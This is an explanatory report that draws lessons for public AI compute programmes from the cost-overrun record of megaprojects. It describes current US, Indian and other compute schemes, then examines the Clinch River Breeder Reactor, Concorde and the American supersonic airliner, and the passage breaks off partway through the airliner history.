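# Lessons from failed state-backed megaprojects for public AI compute programmes

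## Public AI compute and the record of large public projects

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models, along with the chips, software and buildings that provide it. Most of that power comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. The usual unit is the GPU hour, one chip running for one hour.

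Public compute is computing capacity that a government pays for or guarantees for chosen users, such as researchers, start-ups or public bodies. The practice is older than the AI boom. *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute (Davies and Vipra, 2025), recounts how defence money paid for much of the development of the first American supercomputers. The national laboratories went on to use such machines for climate models and nuclear weapons simulations.

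AI has changed the argument for public compute. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, begin with public goods, which everybody can benefit from and one person can use without leaving less for others. Scientific knowledge is the usual example. Universities that produce it earn little of its value, so they cannot buy chips on the scale that technology companies do. Many governments also want a domestic AI industry, or at least less dependence on foreign suppliers. Davies and Vipra think supporting public goods and building a domestic industry are in tension, because a country that spends heavily to catch up may only strengthen the few firms that already dominate chips and cloud services.

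Some people doubt that governments should pay for AI compute at all. In a newspaper column, *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) asks whether the computing capacity would be built without public money, and answers that computing gets cheaper every year whoever pays, while a chip is nearly worthless after about eight years. This is a better argument against subsidising companies than universities, because a falling price per calculation does not help a university much if the number of calculations a leading model requires grows faster than the price falls.

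A government that pays for a large AI facility takes on a kind of project with a poor record. The largest facilities are megaprojects, meaning projects that cost about a billion dollars or more and usually involve many public and private parties over several years.

### Owning, subsidising and promising to buy

A government can own the supercomputer itself, as the US Department of Energy owns Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Researchers apply for time on it. The owner decides who uses the machine and for what, but also bears the whole risk that it arrives late, costs too much or becomes outdated. Davies and Vipra add that large public machines are hard to coordinate and that officials struggle to specify the right hardware in advance.

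The state can instead pay part of the cost of a facility that a company builds and owns, often in return for reserved capacity. The same public money then supports more construction, but the government has less say once it has paid the grant.

The remaining form is a purchase commitment, a government promise to buy computing time once a privately financed facility is running. The government becomes the anchor customer, the large early buyer whose contract makes banks willing to lend. It spends little or nothing until the facility works, so the promise looks cheap at first. The risk is that the market price will fall below the agreed price. Suppose a government commits $200 million to buy 20 million GPU hours a year for five years at $2 an hour. If the market price drops to $1 after two years, the government overpays by $20 million in each of the remaining three. If a shortage instead doubles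 the price to $4, the government pays half the market price.

A government that hands out compute vouchers pays only for the hours people use, so it can stop quickly. But a builder can borrow little against payments that depend on use. Davies and Vipra warn that this kind of support may simply subsidise incumbents.

### The main programmes in December 2026

The United States has two public AI compute programmes. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers time on federal supercomputers and on cloud services that companies donate. Nagar and Eaves calculated in 2025 that it amounted to roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they thought too few for the country's researchers. In September 2026, according to UC San Diego's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the NSF awarded $35 million over five years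 for an operations centre that is to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The money covers coordination, a web portal and user support, but not chips. The NSF has also started a $100 million programme of regional AI hubs, beginning with ten (Bennet 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). *Building the Future of AI Accessibility* (Hoke 2026) expands NAIRR as "National Architecture for Innovation, Research, and Resource-sharing", probably because an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to adopt the term "super intelligence". NSF's *Super Intelligence* page cites that order but still lists the pilot under its old name.

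The Genesis Mission is larger and vaguer. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, under the Department of Energy, to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). It had no defined budget at launch (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion pledge came eight months later, and the White House will draw the money from the NSF, NASA and other agencies while total federal research spending is due to fall. Zhang reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes claims that his office is diverting research funds to it. Eleven companies have promised a further $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia (Wilkinson 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*).

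The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. The mission's first supercomputer, Lux, went live in November 2026 and entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in 14th place. Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) identifies Lux as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the department and the chip company AMD. These results do not yet measure scientific productivity, and nobody can say whether the mission is over budget because it had no budget for most of its first year.

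India relies mainly on subsidised GPU hours. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years (a crore is ten million, so about $1.25 billion at the time). Sahdev puts the stock at more than 38,000 GPUs, which private providers rent out at a subsidised rate of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is about 245 hours per GPU, or ten days of running the whole stock, so the number of GPUs reveals little about their use. The GPUs are not necessarily idle, because the providers can sell to others, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) suggests that they will.

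Canada combines several forms of support. Its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy of December 2024 set out C$2 billion: up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to help companies build data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing time. Japan's economy ministry relies on construction subsidies. In April 2024 it promised five domestic cloud firms up to 72.5 billion yen, most of it for Sakura Internet. South Korea sought private partners for a National AI Computing Center costing up to 2.5 trillion won, but two calls for bids in 2025 drew no bidders. Companies disliked the 51 per cent public stake and a clause that could oblige them to buy it back. After the government cut its stake below 30 per cent and dropped the clause, one consortium, led by Samsung SDS, applied.

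Britain has its AI Research Resource, and the European Union has its AI factories and planned AI gigafactories.

### How often large projects go to plan

The best-known figures on large projects come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer who has collected project data since the 1990s. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner, uses his database of more than 16,000 projects from 136 countries, in fields from dams to software. Of these, 47.9 per cent finished on budget or better. Only 8.5 per cent finished both on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

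Flyvbjerg measures cost overrun as the final cost minus the estimate at the time of the decision to go ahead, in constant prices, as a share of that estimate. A project that wins approval at $100 million and costs $150 million after inflation is taken out has an overrun of 50 per cent. The averages differ enormously by type:

| Project type | Mean overrun | Share of projects at least 50% over | Mean overrun of those projects |
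|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | 48% | 427% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology (IT) | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

The IT row stands out because fewer than one IT project in five goes badly over budget, a smaller share than for rail, but those that do have very large overruns. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) found the same pattern in an earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects. The mean overrun was 27 per cent, but one project in six overran by 200 per cent on average, which implies that the other five sixths came in slightly under budget on average.

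The mean IT overrun rose from 27 to 73 per cent between the two sets of figures. The samples differ, but the shape of the distribution may also help explain the rise. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) finds that the largest overruns follow a power law, in which the frequency of an overrun of size x is proportional to x raised to the power −α. If α is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite mean, because very large overruns are not rare enough to offset their size. The paper estimates that α is below 2 for the tail. Any finite sample still has an average, but that average tends to rise as the sample grows and includes larger overruns. A planner who budgets for the "typical" IT overrun is therefore relying on a figure that depends on how many projects were sampled.

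### The quarrel over baselines

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's method in a 2018 paper on transport projects whose title begins *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*. Their main complaint concerns the baseline, the approved cost, schedule and scope against which people measure later changes. Projects often change between the decision to build and the signing of a contract, as when a station gains platforms or a road gains a junction. The final cost is then for a different project from the one first estimated, so part of the gap between the two figures comes from changes to the plan.

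The size of a cost overrun can depend heavily on the baseline. If ministers approve a computing centre at $400 million, it goes to contract at $520 million and it ends up costing $560 million, the overrun is 40 per cent measured from approval and 8 per cent measured from contract.

Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the right baseline depends on the question. The contract price is enough to judge how well a builder kept to a contract. Judging whether the people who approved a project knew what they were approving requires the estimate they had at the time. That estimate seems the right baseline for a government deciding whether to fund a computing centre. The critics' point is still a reason not to compare overruns from studies that use baselines from different stages of a project. The database is also not public, so outsiders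 cannot recalculate the averages.

### Why estimates run low, and one remedy

Optimism bias is planners' unintentional tendency to underestimate the cost, time and risk of their own projects. In strategic understatement, promoters deliberately keep the estimate low because a truthful one might lose them the approval. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl argued that deliberate understatement explained the low estimates. They reasoned that honest forecasters would err in both directions and learn from their mistakes, but nine in ten projects had cost more than forecast, and the forecasts had not improved in seventy years.

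That inference is weaker than it looks, since sincere optimists also err in one direction and may learn slowly. A third possibility is selection, which Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 can produce overruns on its own. If governments choose the projects that look cheapest for their benefits, they will disproportionately pick those with cost estimates that are too low, so the chosen projects will overrun on average even if every forecaster was unbiased.

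Reference class forecasting works whichever explanation is true. The forecaster sets aside the project's own plan, collects finished projects of a similar kind, lists how far each ran over, and adjusts the new estimate according to how much risk the funder will accept. The idea comes from psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

For example, a ministry might plan a computing centre at $500 million and find ten comparable projects with cost overruns of −5, 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 120 and 400 per cent. Half the overruns were 20 per cent or less and half were 30 or more, so for an even chance of staying within budget the ministry adds about 25 per cent and asks for $625 million. Eight of the ten were 60 per cent or less, so for an 80 per cent chance it asks for $800 million. The method uses the whole list rather than the mean because the worst project alone raises the mean overrun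 from 31 to 68 per cent. An $800 million budget would still not cover a repeat of that project's overrun, which would bring the cost to $2.5 billion.

The weak point of reference class forecasting is that the choice of class largely determines the forecast. An AI data centre is both an IT project and a building. Its promoters could also compare it to a solar farm, since both consist of thousands of identical units, and solar farms hardly overrun.

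### What counts as failure

A project can fail by going over budget or by not producing what its promoters promised, such as electricity, aircraft sales or research. It can also fail by continuing after the case for it has gone, often because its jobs and contracts have won it political support.

A project can fail in one sense and succeed in another. The Sydney Opera House cost about fourteen times its estimate, yet few people wish Australia had stopped building it. A computing centre could open on time and on budget, but then have half its capacity go unused.

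The last kind of failure is the hardest to see, because it is easy to count money already spent. That money is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. The decision to continue should compare the cost to complete with the value of the finished project plus the termination cost (contract settlements, site restoration and refunds to partners). Suppose a government has spent $900 million on a facility that needs $300 million more and will be worth $250 million. It should stop if stopping costs less than $50 million. If stopping would cost $100 million, it should finish, however bad the original decision was.

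## The Clinch River Breeder Reactor, 1970 to 1983

In 1970 Congress authorised a new kind of nuclear reactor beside the Clinch River near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It was a demonstration programme, a publicly subsidised project that builds a technology at or near full scale to show that it works and can be profitable. The Senate cut off funding in 1983, after the project had cost about $1.7 billion. Contractors had made many of the parts and begun to prepare the site, but they had not built the reactor.

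### Why the government wanted a breeder

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form whose atoms split easily enough to keep an ordinary reactor running. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which an ordinary reactor leaves largely unused. A breeder reactor turns it into fuel. The core burns plutonium, and a blanket of natural uranium surrounds the core. Neutrons from the core turn some of the uranium-238 into more plutonium, which a chemical plant can then extract, a step known as reprocessing. A successful breeder makes more plutonium than it burns. Breeders could stretch American uranium for hundreds of years, according to GAO's *The Liquid Metal Fast Breeder Reactor* (1982). (GAO, the General Accounting Office, audited federal programmes for Congress.)

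The fear of a uranium shortage went back to the wartime atomic bomb project, whose scientists thought in 1944 that the world's usable uranium could supply American electricity for only a year and a half. Large finds in the 1950s ended that worry, according to *The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982), but a rush of reactor orders revived it. When Clinch River began, planners expected 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, or about 1,200 large reactors (GAO, 1981). So many reactors would have needed more uranium than the known reserves held. As late as 1975, the government's energy research agency expected 186 commercial breeders by 2000, according to *Liquid metal fast breeder reactor program*, a report to Congress.

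Clinch River was planned as a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, with an output of roughly 375 megawatts, about a third of commercial size. It was meant to show that a breeder could get a licence and run reliably on an electricity grid.

### The capped private share

The electricity industry was supposed to be a partner. More than 750 utilities pledged $257 million plus interest, and the government agreed to pay everything else, including any cost increases. The utilities were entitled to the technical information and shared the patent and licensing rights, while the Department of Energy paid the operating costs. GAO's *Analysis of Studies on Alternative Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983) describes these terms.

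England, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says the utilities based their pledge on a 1971 estimate of $400 million, which would have made them the majority funders. A year later the estimate was nearly $700 million, but the pledge had not changed. GAO's history starts at about $700 million, so the lower figure is less certain. At the higher estimate, the pledge covered 37 per cent of the expected cost. By 1983 the estimate was $4 billion, and the pledge, with interest, covered about 9 per cent.

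The fixed contribution did not itself raise construction costs, but it meant that the utilities, which were best placed to judge whether a breeder was worth its price, lost nothing when the price rose. If they had owed 37 per cent of the total, their share would have reached about $1.3 billion by 1982, and they would have had good reason to demand a cheaper design or leave. An industry executive told England that utilities backed the project because "it costs them virtually nothing". By late 1982 they had contributed $122 million, half of it in kind, and their lawyer was arguing that delays had released them from paying the rest.

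The cap therefore explains why nobody outside government resisted the rising estimates better than it explains why they rose.

### From $700 million to $4 billion

Most of the figures below come from GAO and the Congressional Budget Office's *Comparative Analysis of Alternative Financing Plans for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1983). They are in dollars of the year the money would be spent, so they include inflation.

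| Year of estimate | Estimated cost | Expected start |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 (England only) | $400 million | – |
| 1972 | $699 million | 1980 |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | 1982 |
| 1976 | $1.9 billion | 1983 |
| 1979 | $2.6 billion | 1987 |
| 1981 | $3.2 billion | 1990 |
| 1982 | $3.6 billion | 1989 |
| 1983 | $4 billion | 1990 |

The last step is partly a change in accounting, because the 1982 figure subtracts the net income officials expected from five years of electricity sales and the 1983 figure does not.

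The largest proportional increase in the cost estimate after 1972 came in 1974, when engineers finished the detailed design. GAO (1982) found that the earlier $699 million estimate was based on contractors' proposals and on the assumption that the nuclear part of the plant could replace the boiler in an existing coal-fired power station. Inflation was high in those years but explains only part of the increase, since even a generous allowance of 50 per cent would have raised the estimate only to about $1.05 billion. Most of the rest came from learning what the plant would require.

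Here too, the size of the cost increase depends on the baseline. By 1982 the cost had risen by more than 400 per cent from the 1972 figure and had roughly doubled from the figure for the 1974 design. Congress had committed itself on the 1972 figure, when it knew very little about the plant.

The later estimates also left out some costs. In 1982 officials allowed $10 million for plutonium that GAO valued at between $143 million and $1.2 billion, depending on whether it came from existing stocks or new production. They set aside 9 per cent of construction costs for unexpected expenses, while the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that was to run the reactor, held 16 to 22 per cent of remaining costs in reserve on conventional plants that were already mostly built.

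### The case weakens

By 1981 the forecast for nuclear capacity in 2000 had fallen from 1,200 gigawatts to about 200, and the country actually had about 100 that year. Electricity prices rose after the 1973 oil embargo, demand grew more slowly than utilities had assumed, and utilities cancelled reactors. Prospectors were also finding more uranium, and the Department of Energy's estimate of the amount recoverable at up to $50 a pound rose from about 2.5 million tons in 1974 to 3.5 million in 1980. By 1982 GAO judged that supplies would last ordinary reactors well past 2020, and the department expected breeders to become economical between 2025 and 2035.

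Officials had also raised their estimate of how much more a breeder would cost to build than an ordinary reactor, from about 10 per cent in 1971 to about 30 per cent ten years later. Cheap fuel could not easily make up the difference, because fuel was only 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of electricity from an ordinary reactor. In England's most favourable analysis, the price of uranium had to rise more than tenfold, to $188 a pound, before a breeder could compete.

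Spending still rose, reaching $674 million by 1979 and about $1 billion by the end of 1980, by GAO's figures. It had reached $1.66 billion by September 1983, according to Peach's (1983) testimony to Congress for GAO, *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*.

As the forecasts fell, GAO argued that nobody could predict demand or uranium supplies forty years ahead, so it was prudent to build the plant and keep the option open. The argument had some merit, since the earlier forecasts had been badly wrong. But uncertainty is not a reason to build rather than wait. If the need was decades away, the government could have continued its research and built a better design later. GAO acknowledged in 1982 that the department's schedule might produce a breeder well before any utility had a reason to order one.

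### Carter against Congress

Plutonium can fuel weapons as well as reactors, which had worried the Ford administration in 1976. In April 1977 President Carter made this a reason to stop the project. He argued that international trade in plutonium fuel would help more countries get nuclear weapons, and that commercial breeders were not yet necessary. He also thought Clinch River was too small, too expensive and technically obsolete. In November he vetoed the Department of Energy's authorisation bill, mainly because it contained money for the project.

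GAO examined these reasons in *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1979) and rejected most of them. Its investigators found no one who could name an obsolete component. They also thought that stopping one American plant would do little against proliferation while France, the Soviet Union, Britain and Japan continued their breeder programmes. GAO based this second judgement largely on interviews with officials, reactor makers and utilities, and its list of sources includes only one public interest group.

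Congress continued to fund the project, but the Carter administration blocked its progress. The administration spent about $15 million a month on design and components while suspending licensing and doing no work on the site, an approach GAO called "marching in place".

The project had supporters far from Tennessee. Westinghouse, in Pennsylvania, led the work on the reactor, Burns and Roe of New Jersey designed the rest of the plant, and Stone and Webster of Boston was to build it. The utilities that had pledged money were spread across the country. Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican leader in the Senate, also supported the project. The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll later based a general theory of public technology programmes partly on this kind of support.

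The contractors had also ordered the equipment early. Of the $1.15 billion spent by September 1981, about $890 million had gone on the reactor and its steam system and only $21 million on construction. A member of Congress could therefore point to expensive hardware that would become scrap if the project were cancelled. GAO's list of the consequences of stopping included the possible waste of much of the $674 million already spent. That money was a sunk cost. The figure that mattered, from the same list, was that finishing the reactor would cost the government about $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion more than ending it.

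GAO supported finishing the Clinch River reactor only if the country wanted a strong breeder programme. Carter and Congress both claimed to want one, so GAO took that goal as given and assessed whether the reactor was a sensible next step. In 1981, members of Congress asked whether GAO had compared breeders with alternatives such as solar cells. It answered that it had not, because its purpose was to judge how to manage the programme rather than whether the country needed it. Given that purpose, GAO could hardly have recommended giving up breeders.

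### How it ended

President Reagan revived the project in 1981, and in August 1982 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allowed site preparation to begin. Environmental groups had long opposed the breeder, and by then the federal deficit had led conservatives who liked nuclear power to object to the project's cost. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinch River* (1982) compared it to the supersonic airliner that Congress had abandoned a decade earlier. In September 1982 a Senate motion to end the funding failed by one vote while three senators unsympathetic to the project were out of town.

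Both groups took their numbers from GAO's audits, although GAO had not joined them. In September 1982 GAO calculated that interest on the federal money could exceed $3.9 billion by 1994, on top of the construction cost. England's total of $8 billion to $11 billion included interest, plutonium, reprocessing and likely delays. Interest is a real cost that private utilities include in their estimates, but the Department of Energy normally did not, so the larger totals are not comparable with the official figures for other federal projects. GAO's *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (1982), published that December, found no basis for questioning the department's construction figures, but it did find that less optimistic assumptions could cut the department's revenue forecast by as much as $3.6 billion. GAO still advised Congress not to let cost dominate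 the decision, because this was a research project.

Congress judged the project by whether it could attract private investment. In December 1982 it told the Department of Energy to look for more private money, and early in 1983 the energy secretary doubted that funding would continue without it.

The industry's plan, which reached Congress that August, offered $675 million in loans and $150 million from investors who would own part of the plant. The government would put in $1.5 billion more and pay for all cost overruns. It would also guarantee lenders and investors their money back with a return, whether or not the reactor worked. Most of the private money was in effect a loan to the government at a higher rate than the Treasury paid.

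The Congressional Budget Office estimated that up to 1990 the plan would save the government $825 million in construction spending and lose it $159 million in tax, a net saving of $666 million. Over the following thirty years the government would give up $3.3 billion in electricity income and another $361 million in tax, and collect about $1.05 billion in tax on the investors' and lenders' income. After discounting, which gives less weight to later sums, the private plan would have cost the government almost $250 million more than funding the reactor directly. Investors with a government guarantee would have earned about 37 per cent a year after tax. The administration also hoped to avoid the normal legislative process by attaching the plan to a stopgap spending bill, according to *Clinch River* (1983), the record of a September hearing of the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and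 Power.

The plan hurt the project more than any audit because it showed what investors thought the reactor was worth without a guarantee. The industry's own task force had put the plant's market value at about $1.1 billion, including tax savings, but finishing it would take another $2.5 billion. Only the plant's research value and the avoided cost of termination could have justified spending the difference, and by then the department did not expect breeders to be economical for another forty years.

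Congress left Clinch River out of the main energy spending bill for 1984 while it considered the plan. Work continued because earlier appropriations had no expiry date (GAO, *Questions Regarding Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project Funding and Costs*, 1982). On 26 October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against any further financing, and the project ended.

### Did the opponents cause the overrun?

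The defenders' best argument is that Clinch River became expensive because its opponents delayed it. The Carter administration suspended licensing for years, and GAO's *Update of Cost Information on Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1981) found that resuming it would probably delay construction by three years. Project officials estimated that delay cost about $17 million a month. GAO also attributed much of the cost increase to delays and changes in the programme's emphasis.

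At $17 million a month, the 64 months between Carter's announcement and permission to prepare the site cost about $1.1 billion, a little over a third of the rise in the project's estimated cost from $699 million to $3.6 billion. The $1.1 billion figure is probably too high, since a month's delay cost less in 1977 dollars than in 1982 dollars. Another $1.2 billion of the rise had happened by 1976, before Carter took office, and the start date had already slipped by three years.

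Inflation also accounted for most of the cost of delay. The project still had about $2.2 billion to spend in 1982, and its planners assumed that prices would rise by 8 per cent a year. At that rate, inflation added about $15 million of the $17 million that each month of delay cost. Taxpayers would have paid the higher figure in dollars that were worth less, so the delay explains much less of the overrun in constant prices.

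The French breeders offer a rough comparison, because the French government wanted them built. Phénix, a 250-megawatt plant, cost nearly 50 per cent more than early estimates. The estimate for its successor, Super-Phénix, rose from about $400 million in 1974 to between $2 billion and $2.6 billion by 1981. GAO got these figures from the Department of Energy and warned that they were sketchy. Even so, they make it hard to blame Carter for most of the cost growth at Clinch River, where the estimate rose most steeply before he took any action on the project.

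## Concorde and the American supersonic airliner

In the early 1960s Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union all wanted to build airliners that flew faster than sound. Britain and France built Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The American government spent about $1 billion on a rival before Congress ended the project in 1971, and no prototype flew. Both projects faced doubts about whether airlines would buy the aircraft, but the United States could stop by refusing to vote more money, while Britain and France were bound by a treaty.

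### A treaty with no way out

The British and French governments signed the Concorde agreement in London on 29 November 1962. Its seven short articles, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, commit the two countries to share work, spending and sales income equally, and create a standing committee of officials to supervise progress. They do not limit the cost, set a date for a review or describe how either country could leave. A British minister later confirmed in Parliament that the agreement had no break clause and did not define how far the aircraft could change before it counted as a new design (Hansard, 1973). According to an economics page from San José State University, the governments signed on the basis of a very sketchy design study that the British Treasury had never formally appraised.

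The two countries expected development to cost £150 million to £170 million. Official figures in Hansard (1974) and Hansard (1976) show how the estimate changed:

| Date of estimate | Cost in money of the day | Cost in 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million |
| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
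| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |
| March 1976 | £1,154 million | – |

Inflation accounts for much of the headline increase, but the overrun by the end of 1973 was still between 240 and 280 per cent in constant prices. Tony Benn, the minister responsible in the late 1960s, attributed the real increase to design changes and to underestimating the work. He told Parliament that he could not give a separate cost for delays because these two factors had caused them (Hansard, 1969).

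Some accounts make the overrun look worse by comparing a final cost of £1.3 billion with an original estimate of £70 million. The £70 million probably covers only the British half, for which Hansard (1969) gives a 1962 estimate of £75 million to £85 million.

The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, of which 14 entered airline service. British Airways and Air France were the only airlines to buy any. They took seven each and received considerable subsidies to buy them, according to BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde*.

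### The attempt to leave

Harold Wilson's Labour government took office in October 1964, found a large balance-of-payments deficit and decided to cancel several expensive prestige projects. Wilson sent his aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, to Paris to say Britain wanted to withdraw from Concorde. The French government responded by cutting off diplomatic communication, according to the British government history blog post *Concorde's first British test flight, 50 years on* (2019).

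Ministers then discovered that the agreement was an international treaty rather than a commercial contract. In *A Treaty too Far?*, Johnman and Lynch (2002) describe the resulting argument that cancelling was likely to cost even more than continuing, because a country that withdrew could face heavy penalties. Yet Jenkins had told Parliament that the agreement did not provide for any payment on termination (Hansard, 1964). These statements can both be true, because the treaty did not set a price for leaving, so France could have sued and a court would have had to decide what Britain owed.

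In January 1965 Jenkins announced that the government still had doubts about the finances but would stand by its treaty obligations (Hansard, 1965).

The comparison between leaving and staying relied on a cost estimate that was far too low. The 1964 estimate of Britain's half of the development cost was about £125 million in 1962 prices, and the 1973 estimate was about £288 million in the same prices. If ministers had known the later figure, the penalty for leaving would have had to be more than twice as large to make staying cheaper. Optimism bias, usually discussed as a reason governments start projects, also makes finishing them look cheaper than it is.

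The cabinet considered leaving the project again in March 1969, a month before the first British test flight. The attorney general now advised that leaving carried a "fifty-fifty chance" of unacceptable costs. On the same day Benn, whose constituency was in Bristol, reminded the cabinet that 16,000 people were building Concorde, half of them in Bristol. The cabinet put off the decision and slowed the spending. Hansard's *Anglo-French Concorde Agreement* records that at some point in these years an MP asked the government to seek a clause allowing either country to leave with three months' notice, and the government answered only "No".

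### Was it the Concorde fallacy?

The sunk cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. The biologists Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle helped to attach Concorde's name to it in 1976, when they criticised the idea that an animal should be less willing to desert its young the more effort it has already put into them. They argued that the animal should instead compare the future effort of raising these young with the alternatives. Governments that kept paying for Concorde because they had already paid so much would have made the same mistake.

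In 1964 the new British government wanted to stop Concorde, but continued because it expected leaving the treaty with France to be expensive. The treaty was two years old and most of the money was still unspent. The sunk cost fallacy is a poor description of this decision because the government was trying to avoid a future cost.

By 1969 Britain had spent about £155 million, so there was more sunk cost to bias the decision towards continuing. The treaty had also become a weaker reason to continue. Britain's half of the estimated £730 million development cost was £365 million, which left roughly £210 million to pay. With an even chance of losing in court, the expected penalty for cancelling would have matched that sum only if the damages were about £420 million, more than half the cost of developing the whole aircraft. Compensation to British contractors would lower this threshold somewhat,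 and a government that had devalued its currency sixteen months earlier may have been unwilling to gamble. Even so, legal risk alone does not seem enough to justify going on.

The rest of the explanation is probably jobs and foreign policy. Benn argued to the cabinet about how cancellation would affect Bristol and the rest of the aircraft industry. The Conservative government elected in 1970 wanted closer ties with Europe, and Concorde was part of that policy. These reasons concerned the future, whether or not they were worth the money.

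The past spending may still have influenced ministers, who were unlikely to have written that down. In 1969 the *Guardian* warned that the more national pride went into the project, the harder it would be to judge the project impartially.

The treaty also does not explain why France continued. If both governments had wanted to stop, they could have ended the agreement without anyone suing, so the treaty kept Britain in the project only because France wanted the aircraft. Johnman and Lynch conclude that both countries signed more for technological and political reasons than for economic ones.

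### The American terms

President Kennedy announced the American project on 5 June 1963, the day after the airline Pan American disclosed that it had taken options on six Concordes. The American aircraft, usually called the SST (supersonic transport), was to be larger and faster than Concorde, with a titanium body because aluminium cannot withstand the heat of friction much above twice the speed of sound.

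At Clinch River the utilities' contribution stayed fixed while the cost rose, whereas the SST programme began with a limit on the government's contribution. According to Bugos (1976), *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, the government would pay 75 per cent of the cost, up to $750 million, and manufacturers would pay the rest, including most of any overrun. Within two weeks four companies had said that they probably could not take part. Two financial advisers to the White House suggested a 90 per cent government share that December, and the companies kept pressing for better terms. When the government awarded the main development contracts to Boeing and General Electric at the end of 1966, it agreed to pay 90 per cent and applied that rate retroactively to the previous stage of work.

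Bugos blames the original formula for driving capable firms out of the competition and recommends repayment after success instead. But the companies' reluctance was also evidence about the airliner's prospects, because they knew more than anyone about building and selling airliners and would not risk a quarter of the cost on this one.

The government expected to recover its investment with 4.5 per cent interest through a 15 per cent royalty on sales made after the manufacturers had covered their production costs. By 1971 that investment was expected to reach $1.3 billion, and the estimated price of an aircraft had risen from $10–15 million to $60–80 million. At those prices the royalty would have been $9–12 million per aircraft, so repaying the principal alone would have required roughly 110 to 145 sales beyond the break-even point. Airlines had reserved 122 aircraft in total. A member of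 Congress also complained in the Congressional Record (1971) that the royalties were due only if the aircraft met certain specifications, such as titanium construction.

The government would therefore receive royalties only if the aircraft succeeded, which the companies themselves doubted, and it had no claim on the companies if the aircraft failed.

### Sonic booms over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave behind it, which people on the ground hear as an explosion. The boom follows the aircraft for the whole supersonic part of the flight, along a strip tens of miles wide, not just when the aircraft passes the speed of sound.

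Kennedy's proposal limited the SST's booms to an overpressure, or sudden rise in air pressure, of 2 pounds per square foot while accelerating and 1.5 while cruising. It compared 2.5 pounds to thunder at close range. *The Supersonic Transport* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the project, tested the public's tolerance in 1964. For five months, supersonic flights exposed the 300,000 people of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, averaging 1.3 pounds. More than 15,000 people complained and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster, for which the government paid $218,000. At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms.

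That could optimistically be called a majority, and the project's director still predicted in 1968 that people would come to accept the noise. But the test booms were weaker than the limits set for the real aircraft, and the design soon exceeded those limits. An official had told the *New York Times* in 1966, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." Boeing had won its contract largely with a wing that swung back in flight. In October 1968 it admitted that the machinery was too heavy and switched to a fixed wing much like the one in Lockheed's losing design. The aircraft now weighed 750,000 pounds instead of 350,000, and its expected boom was 2 pounds per square foot while cruising and 3.5 while accelerating.

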